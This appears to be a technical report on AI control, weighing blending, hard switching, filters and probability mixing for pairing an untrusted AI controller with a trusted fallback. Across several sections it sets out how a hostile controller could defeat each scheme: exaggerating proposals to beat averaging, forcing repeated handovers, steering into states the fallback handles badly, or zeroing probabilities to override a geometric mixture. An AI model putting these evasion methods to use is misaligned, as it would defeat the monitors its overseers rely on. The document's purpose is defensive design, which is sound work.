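Most experience with averaging two controllers' commands comes from shared autonomy, where neither the person nor the robot can easily do the job alone. A person steering a robot arm directly is slow because a joystick is imprecise and has fewer axes than the arm. The robot can plan an exact grasp but is not told which object the person wants. Averaging their commands combines the person's choice of object with the robot's precision and leaves the person some control throughout.

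In shared autonomy, the person's goal is usually the right one, and the machine helps them reach it. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, give the example of someone who knows to take more care near a glass of water than near a box of tissues. An untrusted AI may instead control the machine precisely while pursuing a goal nobody wants. Averaging the two parties' commands can smooth out a clumsy reach for the right bottle, but if one party reaches for the right bottle and the other for the wrong one, the average sends the hand between them.

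### When shared control is faster

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to make a robot grasp the farther of two objects on a table by moving their own arms. They compared the timid setting, which caps the robot's share of control, with the aggressive one, which allows a full takeover. In half the tasks, the robot helped the student move towards the right object. In the other half, it headed for whichever object was closer to the student's arm position, and at first this was the wrong one. The robot's confidence grew as the arm approached the object it had picked, so a student who passed close to the nearer object could trigger a full takeover towards the wrong goal.

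All eight students were faster with aggressive help when the grasp was hard and the robot had the right goal, but timid help was faster when the robot had the wrong goal. Over all the tasks, aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer, a large difference when the average task took about 28 seconds. But the robot had the wrong goal in half of the tasks by design, far above the 16% break-even rate that Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee estimated.

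Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, compared blending with hindsight optimization, in which the robot chooses every movement. For each possible movement a, the robot estimates

Σ P(G)·Q_G(a),

where P(G) is the probability that the person wants object G, and Q_G(a) is the cost of making that movement and then finishing the task if G is the goal. The robot moves in the direction that lowers this sum fastest. Suppose that one object is ahead and to the left, another is equally far ahead and to the right, and both are equally likely. The leftward and rightward terms cancel, but moving forward brings the hand closer to both objects, so the robot can start helping before it knows the goal.

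Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. They finished faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021) when the robot chose the movements than with blending. However, blending gave no assistance until the hand came within a set distance of an object, while the other system assisted from the start. Some of the time saved may therefore come from helping earlier, and a blend that also started early might have done better.

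In a 2026 study, Smith and colleagues asked 14 novices to correct a robot that was putting a can in a cupboard or scooping almonds. The novices used both BlenDAgger, which blends human and robot control, and HG-DAgger, which hands full control to the human. They completed the tasks faster with blending and spent fewer time steps intervening. The evidence for the difference in speed was fairly strong, with a Bayes factor of 13, meaning that the data were 13 times as likely if the methods differed as if they did not. For two experienced operators, both co-authors, blending cut the time by 5.9%.

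### Safety and what users prefer

These gains in speed provide little evidence about safety. Javdani and colleagues discarded failed grasps and had the person try again. Each system had two failures, one from closing the hand too early and one from knocking the object over. Smith and colleagues compared completion times only for successful attempts and found no clear difference in how often the novices succeeded. In both studies, a failure meant a spoiled grasp or some spilled almonds, so neither tested how people and machines share control in a dangerous situation.

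Users did not always prefer the faster system. Javdani and colleagues' participants rated their preference from 1 (blending) to 7 (the robot choosing every movement), and the average was 2.9. With only ten people, this leaning towards blending was not statistically significant. Participants recognised that the task went faster when the robot chose every movement, but they felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

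In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, students mostly preferred the faster setting. All of them preferred aggressive help for hard grasps when the robot had the right goal, and timid help when it had the wrong one. For easy grasps with the right goal, some chose timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. After seeing the robot make a mistake, students said they distrusted the aggressive setting and could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was heading for the right object.

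BlenDAgger reduced the jumps in the command at the start and end of a correction, but the novices' ratings were evidence against any difference in perceived smoothness. A designer who blends for the user's comfort therefore needs to ask users how it feels as well as measure the motion.

Control over the robot matters to a disabled person who uses it to eat or drink. An untrusted AI has no comparable claim to stay involved, so users' preferences are no reason to let the AI keep partial control after an alarm.

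### The case for undivided control

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that a human expert who steps in should have full control. They were trying to improve on DAgger, which trains a robot on an expert's corrections. At every time step, DAgger makes a weighted random choice between executing the expert's command and the learner's, so a driver who turns the wheel may find that the car responds only some of the time.

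To the driver, this can feel like a delay in the steering. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are sensitive to such delays and change their behaviour over time. Pilots who notice they have lost some authority often respond with larger inputs, which conflict with the control system. Splitting control can therefore make the expert perform worse just when the robot needs help.

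With HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when they see danger, brings the car back to a safe state and then returns control. The team compared the methods on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. In simulation, the controllers trained with HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily. Those trained with DAgger became unstable in later training rounds, as the probability of executing the expert's command fell from 85% in the first round to 44% in the fifth. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay degraded the expert's driving, but they did not measure this. The methods also collected different data, since HG-DAgger recorded only the expert's recoveries, so the type of control may not explain the whole difference.

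The team also trained and tested controllers on a real car with simulated obstacles, over about a kilometre of driving. The HG-DAgger controller had no collisions and never left the road, while the DAgger controller collided once and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little driving to establish a difference.

Full handover did better than a coin toss in this study, whereas in Smith and colleagues' experiments blended corrections produced better policies than full handovers. The two results are compatible, because BlenDAgger changes each side's share of control gradually and gives the person more control when they push harder. Full handover also works well only if the person taking over is competent. When Smith and colleagues retrained the almond-scooping robot on novices' full-handover corrections, its success rate fell to zero, while the novices' blended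 corrections improved it.

Engineers can also use human takeovers to decide when a fallback should take control. Kelly and colleagues used several neural networks as the learner and treated disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. They set a threshold at the average level of doubt in the last quarter of the expert's takeovers. In simulation, the trained controller had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above this threshold as when it started below it. They propose handing control to a more conservative controller when doubt exceeds the threshold, which would be a hard switch.

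### Two pilots at the controls

Airline crews usually have one pilot fly while the other monitors and is ready to take over. Sometimes both use the controls at once, which pilots call dual input. On an Airbus A320, the two sidesticks are not mechanically connected, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The flight computers add the two signals, up to the maximum that one stick could command, unless a pilot presses a takeover button. Holding the button down gives that pilot full control at once, and holding it for about 40 seconds keeps the other stick disabled after the pilot lets go.

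Equal and opposite inputs cancel whether the pilots' signals are added or averaged, but the two rules give different results when the pilots agree. If both pull halfway back, adding the signals produces a full nose-up command, while averaging them produces half of one.

AirAsia flight 8501 is the best-known accident involving dual input. The aircraft, an A320, crashed in Indonesia on 28 December 2014, killing 162 people. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traces the first warnings to cracked soldering in the unit that limits rudder movement. An electrical interruption, probably caused by someone resetting circuit breakers, then disabled two flight computers and disconnected the autopilot. The rudder moved 2° and the aircraft began to roll left. Neither pilot moved a sidestick for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft had banked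 54°.

Dual input came later. According to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*, the captain gave the ambiguous order "pull down", and the first officer pulled his stick back, which led to an uncontrolled climb and a stall. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the aviation site Fighter Sweep describes the first officer pulling fully back while the captain pushed slightly forward. If full back is +1 and the captain's input was −0.2 (an invented figure), the sum is +0.8, still a strong nose-up command.

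The investigators found that the captain did not take over and that the conflicting inputs made the recovery ineffective. Dual input prevented the captain's nose-down input from lowering the nose, although it did not start the emergency or cause the stall. Had he pressed the takeover button, the aircraft would have followed only his commands, though a slight push might still have been too little. The nine seconds without any input show that a handover can also fail by passing control to someone who is not ready to use it.

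Other aircraft handle conflicting inputs differently. *Dual inputs*, an analysis by the French air accident investigator BEA, describes two types whose control columns normally move together but separate when the pilots push hard enough in opposite directions. They are designed this way so that one column still works if the other jams.

| Aircraft | Rule for conflicting inputs | Closest operation | Example |
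|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 | Adds the two signals, up to a limit | None; a sum, not an average | AirAsia 8501: ineffective stall recovery |
| Boeing 777 | Averages the column positions | Blending, w = 0.5 | Paris, 2022: 53 seconds of dual input, then a safe landing |
| ATR 72 | Each column moves the elevator on its own side | Component-wise mixing | Near Sydney, 2014: serious damage to the tail |

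In the Paris incident, the co-pilot broke off the landing and raised the nose quickly. The captain, surprised by the rate, pushed it down. Their columns separated for 12 seconds. Near Sydney, both pilots of the ATR 72 were worried about flying too fast. The co-pilot was raising the nose to slow down when the captain took hold of the controls without saying so. Unaware, the co-pilot pushed the nose down against him. The manoeuvre exceeded the aircraft's load limit and injured a cabin crew member.

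Most dual inputs are brief and harmless. BEA reports that one operator had 0.4 per 1,000 flights on its Boeing 777s in 2022 and 0.44 on its Airbus fleet. The dangerous cases were instinctive reactions to a sudden threat, which is also when a monitor would raise an alarm. Pilots are supposed to announce that they are taking control, but this does not always work. In a 2022 incident on another ATR 72, both pilots kept using the controls after the captain announced that he was taking over. The takeover button on an Airbus is more reliable because it disconnects the other pilot's stick.

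The mixing in these accidents was mostly a by-product of designs meant for other purposes, so they do not prove that averaging is always dangerous. After the accident near Sydney, the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found that the design standard required controls strong enough to withstand dual input but did not require designers to consider how dual input affects control of the aircraft. Designers of a system that blends inputs deliberately would need to analyse that effect.

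### How much transfers to an untrusted AI

Blending works best with a cooperative partner, who eases off when the other party is doing the right thing and whose mistakes vary enough to average out. The learned driver on the small car is clumsy but tries to stay on the track, so the experience with people is relevant to it. A controller that pushes persistently in a harmful direction is different. Suppose that it pushes a robot sideways off its path at 0.5 metres per second, while the fallback steers the robot back at a speed, in metres per second, equal to its distance from the path in metres. The blend comes to rest where

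(1 − w)·0.5 = w·x,

with x the distance from the path. With equal weights, the robot settles half a metre from the path, and with w = 0.8, it settles 0.125 metres away. Only full handover brings it all the way back.

Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, simulated a tree-felling machine with a noisy, uncooperative operator. The autonomous controller took the operator's command into account, but only the controller's own action reached the machine, so the commands were not averaged. The system coped well with this operator. An untrusted AI could advise a trusted controller in the same way, but that controller would need to be able to do the work itself.

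Most shared-autonomy systems also assume that both parties have the same goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's study tested cases where they did not, and found that timid help was better when the robot had the wrong goal. This result does not by itself favour blending over switching, because the timid setting capped the share of the robot, which was the mistaken party. The equivalent for an untrusted AI is to cap the AI's share, and a hard switch to the fallback cuts that share to zero.

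The assumption of bounded inputs transfers more easily. A joystick can move only so far, and software can impose the same kind of limit on an AI, but it has to do so before averaging. On the small car, whose steering ranges from −30° to 30°, a weight of w = 0.8 means that the untrusted controller can change the executed angle by at most 12°. Without that limit, a proposal of 150° would contribute 30° by itself, enough to change a straight course into the sharpest turn the car can make. Even with the limit, engineers still have to show that a 12° change cannot cause an accident.

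People also notice the mixing and adapt to it. Javdani and colleagues' system assumed that users would act as if they had no assistance, but the recorded movements suggested that they did not. Some users who liked the system let the robot do most of the work and gave only small corrections. Users who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. Adaptation can therefore make shared control more efficient or lead the person and the robot to work against each other. The ATR 72 accident shows that this kind of conflict can arise even between two people who want the same thing.

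An AI can adapt to blending without noticing it, because training rewards whatever works under the mixing rule. Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft controllers, for example, learned to leave some of the braking to their filters. Suppose a controller trains under an equal blend while the fallback proposes 0°. To steer at 10°, it has to propose 20°. If the monitor later judges the situation safe and sets the fallback's weight, w, to 0, the car turns at 20° until the controller adjusts. Training with varying weights and telling the controller the current one would reduce this error. But a controller that knows the weight can also calculate how much to exaggerate its proposals to produce a given action.

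## How a harmful system could exploit each arrangement

A controller that trained under a blend may exaggerate its proposals out of habit. A hostile one can calculate exactly how much exaggeration it needs. If it wants the machine to execute an action u*, it solves the blending formula for its own input:

u_U = (u* − w·u_T)/(1 − w).

Suppose the fallback has a weight of 0.8 and proposes 0, and the hostile controller's target is 1. The controller proposes 5, so the machine executes 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, as it would if the controller had full control.

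The defence is to limit the untrusted input before mixing it, as with the small car's steering. Hobbs and colleagues call this clamping. For a range from −1 to 1, the simplest version executes max(−1, min(1, u)). The table shows how clamping affects an attack with the same target and fallback.

| Fallback's weight (w) | Proposal needed to reach 1 | Furthest reach if the input is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
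| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | none is large enough | 0 |

Clamping the result after mixing doesn't work, because the blend of 1 is itself within the range and passes unchanged.

Without the limit, averaging therefore gives no protection unless the fallback has full control. A designer could get the same bound without averaging by executing any proposal within 0.2 of the fallback's action and reducing larger deviations to 0.2.

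The attack requires the hostile controller to know u_T and w, but keeping them secret is a poor defence. A fallback is simple by design, so a controller that reads the same sensors can often work out u_T. If its estimate is wrong by e, the executed action misses the target by only w·e. Hiding the weight may make things worse. If the designer secretly lowers w from 0.8 to 0.7, the proposal of 5 produces an executed action of 1.5 instead of 1.

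### Averages with more participants

Adding more honest participants to the average does not help either. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for computers that train a model together. Each computer proposes a vector, a list of changes to the model, and a central server combines the proposals. A *Byzantine* participant may send anything, and the proof assumes that this participant knows the other proposals and the server's rule for combining them.

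Suppose the server adds up the n proposals V₁ to V_n with fixed non-zero weights λ₁ to λ_n. Then a single Byzantine participant can make the result equal any vector U it likes. If it is the last participant, it sends

V_n = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λ_(n−1)V_(n−1))/λ_n.

The server multiplies this by λ_n, the other proposals cancel, and U remains. With two participants weighted w and 1 − w, this is the attack on the blend. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to identify the attacker. An engineer with one trusted and one untrusted controller already knows which one to exclude, and can do so by setting the untrusted controller's weight to zero, which is a hard switch.

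Robust rules cannot combine proposals just by adding them. Two attackers working together can also defeat a rule that picks the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If three honest participants propose −1, 0 and 1, one attacker can propose 100 and the other 25, the average of all five numbers. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks 25.

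Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues propose, scores each proposal only by its distance to its nearest neighbours, so a distant proposal cannot pull the choice towards it. Their proof requires more than 2f + 2 participants when f of them are attackers, which means at least five for a single attacker. The median of a set of numbers requires fewer, because it lies between two honest values as long as attackers are a minority.

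No robust rule of this kind works for two controllers. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) measure a rule by its worst-case error, which is the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest proposals. They show that with f untrusted controllers out of n, this ratio can be finite only if n > 2f, and is then at least f/(n − 2f). One untrusted controller out of two gives n = 2f, which fails the condition. One out of three gives a minimum of 1, and one out of eleven a minimum of 1/9.

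Taking the median requires only three controllers, the untrusted one and two fallbacks. If the fallbacks steer the small car 20° and 30° to the right, the median lies between those angles whatever the untrusted controller proposes. The engineers have to build a second fallback that does not share the first one's faults, and the untrusted controller, though more capable, can never steer outside the range of the two simple fallbacks.

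The median also ignores information that an average would use. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of an odd number of honest proposals, each randomly +1 or −1. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. This is a fault when training a model, but it would be an advantage for a vehicle with an obstacle straight ahead, since the median of three routes is always one that a controller proposed.

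### How tight the limit has to be

Because an engineer knows which controller to trust, the limit can be centred on the fallback's action instead of on zero. Karimireddy and colleagues propose a similar method, centred clipping, for training models. Each input may lie at most a distance τ from a reference point, and the server averages the inputs after shortening any that lie further away. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the formula. With the fallback's action as the reference point, it becomes

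s = u_T + (u_U − u_T)·min(1, τ/‖u_U − u_T‖),

and s takes the place of u_U in the blend. In the right-hand bend where the small car needs an angle between 16° and 30°, the fallback proposes 30° and a hostile controller could propose −30°, the furthest left the wheels will turn. An equal blend gives 0° and the car leaves the track. If the hostile proposal may differ from the fallback's by at most 10°, the blend is 25°.

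Someone still has to show that the remaining influence is harmless, because small influences can add up. Suppose a hostile controller can push a robot sideways at up to 1 metre per second, and the blend gives the fallback a weight of w = 0.8. If the fallback commands no sideways movement, the robot can drift at 0.2 metres per second and be 12 metres off its path after a minute. A fallback that steers back harder as the distance grows would keep the robot close to its path.

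Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, show how to choose a limit that accounts for this build-up. For a machine with linear equations of motion, they calculate an ellipsoid that contains every state an attacker could reach with inputs within the limits. They then tighten the limits only as far as needed to keep the ellipsoid from overlapping the dangerous states.

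Their example is a simulated convoy of three vehicles travelling one metre apart at 60 kilometres an hour. Each vehicle adds its own cruise controller's command to one received over a network, and the attacker takes over the network commands after 25 seconds. With the original limits of about 1 metre per second squared on the network commands, two vehicles crash. With limits of about 0.2, no attack of this type can cause a crash, but the convoy takes longer to reach its target speed.

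The result depends on the vehicles' own cruise controllers, which keep pulling the convoy back into formation. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues point out that if a machine is unstable without the attacker's input, the set of states an attacker can reach is unbounded. A trusted controller therefore has to react to errors to protect the machine, however large its weight in the blend.

Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* that a fixed limit can be too tight for the machine to do its job. They replace it with a filter between the controller and the motors, which can treat fast and slow changes in the command differently. Their design method looks for a filter that keeps the machine out of dangerous states under any attack while changing the commands by no more than a set amount, though such a filter may not exist for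 every machine.

Another defence is to look for a bias that persists across rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that rules which evaluate each round of proposals separately can never completely remove the attackers' influence, however long training lasts, because an attacker can hide a small bias within the normal variation of honest proposals. They instead average each participant's proposals over time. Suppose honest proposals have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker adds a bias of 0.2. A single round would not reveal the bias, but over 400 rounds the typical error of the average shrinks to 0.05, a quarter of the bias.

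This remedy only partly works for a pair of controllers. In training, all honest participants estimate the same quantity, so a lasting difference is suspicious. But a capable controller is supposed to differ from its fallback, for example by driving faster, so a monitor that treated every lasting difference as an attack would penalise the controller for being better.

### Harm that a hard switch allows

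After a hard switch, the untrusted controller can't influence the system by exaggerating its commands, and the Simplex safety theorem holds whatever the controller proposes. But the theorem covers only the properties that the monitor checks. For example, a monitor that only checks whether the pressure in a tank stays below its rated maximum won't trigger a switch if the controller wears out the metal by raising and lowering the pressure all day.

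Escudero and colleagues describe this kind of harm with two sets of states. The *normal operation set* contains the states in which the machine usually runs, and the *safe set* excludes the states that damage it. A stealthy attack pushes the machine out of the safe set while keeping it in the normal operation set, so the attack raises no suspicion. They expect such attacks to do smaller but longer-lasting damage than open attacks, which operators can spot and stop.

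The defence is to add safety properties that cover more kinds of harm. For the tank, engineers could add a count of pressure cycles to the state and set a maximum for it. The fallback must be able to maintain each added property, here by holding the pressure steady, or the recoverable region will shrink. Engineers can only cover the kinds of harm they think of.

Some of the added properties can concern the computer rather than the machine it controls. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) built a Simplex system for a pendulum that also monitors how long the main controller's program takes to run. The running time normally varied by about 0.6 microseconds, so the monitor would detect malicious code that added more than that. The monitor also times the computer's idle periods, so that an intruder cannot use them to run code. This method suits short, predictable control programs, but it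 would be much harder to apply to a large neural network, whose running time on a graphics processor varies widely, as Nesti and colleagues note.

### Forcing the fallback to take over

A hostile controller can also set off the alarm on purpose. The machine stays safe, but it stops doing useful work. Computer security researchers call this denial of service. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested in 2025 kept its fallback in control for 12.45 seconds after every handover. If a hostile controller made one dangerous proposal, lasting a single 0.05-second step, each time it regained control, the fallback would drive 99.6% of the time.

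A hostile controller may be able to exploit a switching design without proposing anything dangerous. In the Black-Box Simplex design of Sheikhi and colleagues, the machine follows its stored plan whenever the monitor runs out of time to check a new one. They warn that the design is poorly suited to systems where this happens often. A hostile controller might cause these timeouts by proposing commands whose consequences take a long time to compute.

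No architecture can make an untrusted controller do good work, since it could always do nothing. But engineers can keep it from repeatedly causing handovers without anyone noticing, usually with a latch that only a person can release. On the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, an operator has to acknowledge a safety stop before the neural network can drive again.

With a latch, though, a single alarm stops the machine until someone responds. That is acceptable for a rover in a corridor but may not be for a vehicle in traffic. One compromise is to latch only after a set number of handovers. If the delivery robot allowed three per hour and latched on the fourth, a hostile controller that stayed within the allowance could waste at most about 37 seconds an hour, or 1% of the time.

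### Steering towards the fallback's weak spots

A more dangerous strategy is to steer the machine into a state that the fallback handles badly and then trigger an alarm. The defence is to check that the next state is recoverable. If the check is correct, the fallback can recover from every state it allows. In practice, engineers estimate which states are recoverable, and a hostile controller needs to find only one that they wrongly classed as recoverable.

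The pendulum that Nesti and colleagues built illustrates the difference between clumsy and hostile controllers. They estimated its recoverable region as an ellipsoid, then simulated points on the edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no state that the estimate wrongly counted as safe, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot absolutely guarantee that none exists.

Their monitor also checks only the current state, without predicting the next one. They explain that a single wrong command near the edge could carry the pendulum out of the true region before the fallback takes over. They left out the prediction because computing time was short, their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Those experiments are reasonable evidence about a network that makes mistakes, but not about a hostile controller, which would wait at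 the edge and then issue the worst command available.

The margin should therefore cover the worst possible command, not the worst one seen in testing. Shrinking the region by the maximum distance the state can move in one step achieves this. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this a common technique.

### Choosing a place on the safe boundary

The smallest safe correction leaves a hostile controller with more influence than a hard switch does. The filter removes only the unsafe part of a proposal, so the controller can still choose any point on the boundary that the motors allow. For the drone that had to satisfy u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1, the filter turned a proposal of (−1, 0) into (0, 1). A proposal of (3, −4) becomes (4, −3), which is also on the boundary but sends the drone fast in a very different direction. Under hard switching, every unsafe proposal would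 produce the fallback's (2, 1).

With a correcting filter, the untrusted controller can also keep the machine at the boundary indefinitely, because the filter doesn't move it back inside. A fallback that takes over usually does, and a dwell time keeps the machine there for a while. Any error in the boundary therefore matters more with a correcting filter.

Suppose the designers of the filter assume a car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but the road is slippery and the true figure is 0.9. The filter allows a speed of 4 metres per second at 8 metres from the wall. The car then needs 8.9 metres to stop and hits the wall at 1.3 metres per second. If the designers had left a margin by assuming braking of 0.8, the filter would have allowed only 3.6 metres per second, about a tenth slower, and the car would have stopped after 7.1 metres.

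A clumsy controller might never expose the error. If the estimate is wrong along 1% of the boundary, and the controller spends 1% of its time at random places on the boundary, it will be where the estimate is wrong about 0.01% of the time. A hostile controller that has found the wrong part can go there and stay. But a controller that relies on the filter isn't necessarily hostile, since controllers trained with a filter can come to depend on it.

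### Mixing by component or by chance

With component-wise mixing, the untrusted controller fully controls its own components. If the fallback steers the small car and a hostile controller sets the speed, the hostile controller can send the car into a bend too fast for any steering angle to keep it on the track. The monitor has to check the combination, as it does for Sheikhi and colleagues' robots, or the speed needs a limit that is safe for every angle the fallback might choose.

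A random mixture gives little protection against a controller that can try repeatedly and needs only one harmful action to succeed. If the system independently chooses the fallback with probability 0.8 each time, there is an 89% chance that it executes at least one of ten harmful proposals.

### Keeping the trusted parts out of reach

Each of these defences is a program, and it fails if the untrusted software can alter it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that a Simplex system is safe only if the fallback and the monitor run correctly. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) adds that such designs assume no failure will affect all the components at once. That assumption is reasonable for random faults but may not hold for a deliberate attack.

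The monitor needs to read the machine's sensors itself, as the Stuxnet worm showed. Stuxnet infected industrial controllers and, as Mohan and colleagues recount, drove motors outside their normal frequency range while the operators' screens showed everything working correctly. The operators' readings came through the infected equipment. In *S3A*, a separate chip therefore reads the sensors, runs the monitor and the fallback, and sends the final command to the motor.

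Nesti and colleagues achieve a similar separation on a single computer by using two virtual machines. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, isolates the untrusted machine, which runs the network, from the trusted one. On the rover, the two machines communicate through two one-way buffers. The trusted machine writes sensor data to one, which the untrusted machine can only read, and the network writes its proposed speed and turning rate to the other. The trusted machine has no internet connection. If the untrusted machine behaves abnormally, the hypervisor can shut it down and restore a clean copy.

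Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack that doubled the network's output, raising the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. As the rover nears an obstacle, the trusted half caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stops it. During the attack, the rover swerved more than usual and triggered both caps, but it completed the roughly 20-metre course without a safety stop. The team concedes that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. The attack changed a number that the network's half could already change, so it tested the speed caps but not the barrier between the halves.

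The same experiment shows why the trusted half has to enforce any limit that a safety case relies on. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the team made the safety zones at the rover's sides small to avoid needless stops. They justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 metre per second. But that limit was inside the untrusted half, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover got through the reported run, but that justification for the small side zones no longer applied.

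Isolation also takes time. On the pendulum, the slowest exchange between the halves, including the network's calculation, took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period. On the rover, more than 99% of messages made the round trip within 10 microseconds, which is negligible in a 100-millisecond period.

Even perfectly isolated controllers can fail together if both receive the same malicious input. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a design called BFT++ that gives the backup controller its inputs after a short delay. If an input crashes the main controller, the backup discards that input unprocessed and takes over. Machines have inertia, so they can tolerate the delay. However, a controller that misbehaves without visibly crashing would not trigger the switch.

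False sensor readings are harder to defend against. The rover's monitor and its neural network both rely on distances from the same laser scanner. If someone fed the scanner false distances, the monitor would register an empty corridor and the fallback would never take over, even though it is isolated and uncorrupted.

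## When actions are text, code or tool calls

A rover's speed and turning rate are numbers, so a computer can average two proposals for them. Many AI agents instead write emails, edit code or make *tool calls* (instructions to other programs), and these outputs have no useful average. If the untrusted model drafts an email accepting an offer and the trusted fallback drafts one declining it, there is no email halfway between them. Averaging the numeric codes that store the letters wouldn't help, because it would turn "a" and "c" into "b" regardless of what the emails mean.

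Splicing two safe texts can produce a dangerous one. One program might back up a folder before deleting it, while another asks the user's permission first. A program made of half the lines of each could delete the folder without a backup or permission. Similarly, a car that averages two safe routes can hit a tree between them.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A system can still combine two models' probabilities before picking a token, or it can let the trusted model edit the untrusted model's draft.

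### Averaging the probabilities

The simplest combination gives each possible output y the probability

p(y) = (1 − w)·p_U(y) + w·p_T(y),

where p_U and p_T are the two models' probabilities. This looks like blending, but it is a random mixture in which the trusted model acts with probability w.

Suppose that at each step an agent can do one harmful thing or one harmless thing. The untrusted model picks the harmful action with probability 0.9 and the trusted model with probability 0.001, and the trusted model's share is w = 0.9. The mixture picks the harmful action with probability

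0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0909,

or 9.1%. Over 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − 0.0909)²⁰, or about 85%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the one step in ten on which the untrusted model acts.

Choosing the model at random once per task instead of once per step reduces the figure to about 12%. The untrusted model still takes a tenth of all steps, but those steps all fall within a tenth of the tasks, and the other tasks carry only the trusted model's small risk.

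### Multiplying the probabilities

A *geometric mixture* multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them:

p(y) = p_U(y)^(1−w) · p_T(y)^w / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the results add up to 1. In the example, the harmful action scores 0.9^0.1 × 0.001^0.9, or about 0.00197, and the harmless one scores 0.1^0.1 × 0.999^0.9, or about 0.794. The harmful action's share of the total is about 0.25%.

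| Method | Harmful action per step | At least one in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted model alone | 90% | almost 100% |
| Random mixture, w = 0.9 | 9.1% | 85% |
| Geometric mixture, w = 0.5 | 8.7% | 84% |
| Geometric mixture, w = 0.9 | 0.25% | 4.8% |
| Trusted model alone | 0.1% | 2.0% |

When the trusted model has a high weight, the geometric mixture gives it almost a veto. In the random mixture at w = 0.9, the untrusted model's 0.9 probability of taking the action adds 9 percentage points of risk, however strongly the trusted model disfavours the action. In the geometric mixture, the trusted model's tiny probability is a factor in the result, so it shrinks the untrusted model's contribution too. If the trusted model's probability is exactly zero, the action is impossible at any weight above zero. The veto is much weaker at w = 0.5, where the geometric mixture is about as risky as the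 random mixture at w = 0.9.

The same arithmetic applies to brilliant actions and harmful ones. Suppose the untrusted model proposes an unusual but correct repair for a faulty program with probability 0.9, while the trusted model gives it a probability of 0.001. The geometric mixture then makes the repair 0.25% of the time and the random mixture 9.1%. A system that suppresses actions the trusted model rates as unlikely therefore also loses much of the benefit of using the untrusted model.

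The untrusted model can also rule out the harmless action by giving it a probability of zero. The product for that action is then zero, and the geometric mixture picks the harmful action with certainty. To prevent this, the system raises any untrusted probability below a fixed minimum to that minimum before multiplying, much like clamping a steering command. With a minimum of one in a million, the chance of the harmful action in the example is at most 0.8%.

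In these figures, each action is a single choice, but a program may contain thousands of tokens. No computer can calculate Z over all possible programs, so a system has to multiply the probabilities one token at a time. The trusted model may assign an ordinary probability to each token of a harmful program, especially given the tokens before it, in which case the veto never takes effect.

### Staying close to a trusted model

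Developers build a similar rule into training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model behaviour that its designers never wanted. To limit this, they reward the model while penalising its distance from a trusted *base model*. The training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

average reward − β · Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/p_T(y)).

The sum is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far p has moved from the base model's probabilities p_T, and β sets the size of the penalty. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each output by an exponential of its reward r(y):

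p(y) ∝ p_T(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The geometric mixture is the special case where the reward for each output y is log(p_U(y)/p_T(y)). The solution is then proportional to p_U(y)^(1/β)·p_T(y)^(1−1/β), so the weight on p_T is w = 1 − 1/β. A penalty of β = 10 gives the weight of 0.9 used in the example.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can stop being reliable for an advanced AI when the base model only predicts what someone trustworthy would do. A prediction has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the base model is 99% sure that a trusted administrator would never delete certain records, and 1% sure that the administrator would delete them one time in ten. It then gives deletion a probability of 0.001.

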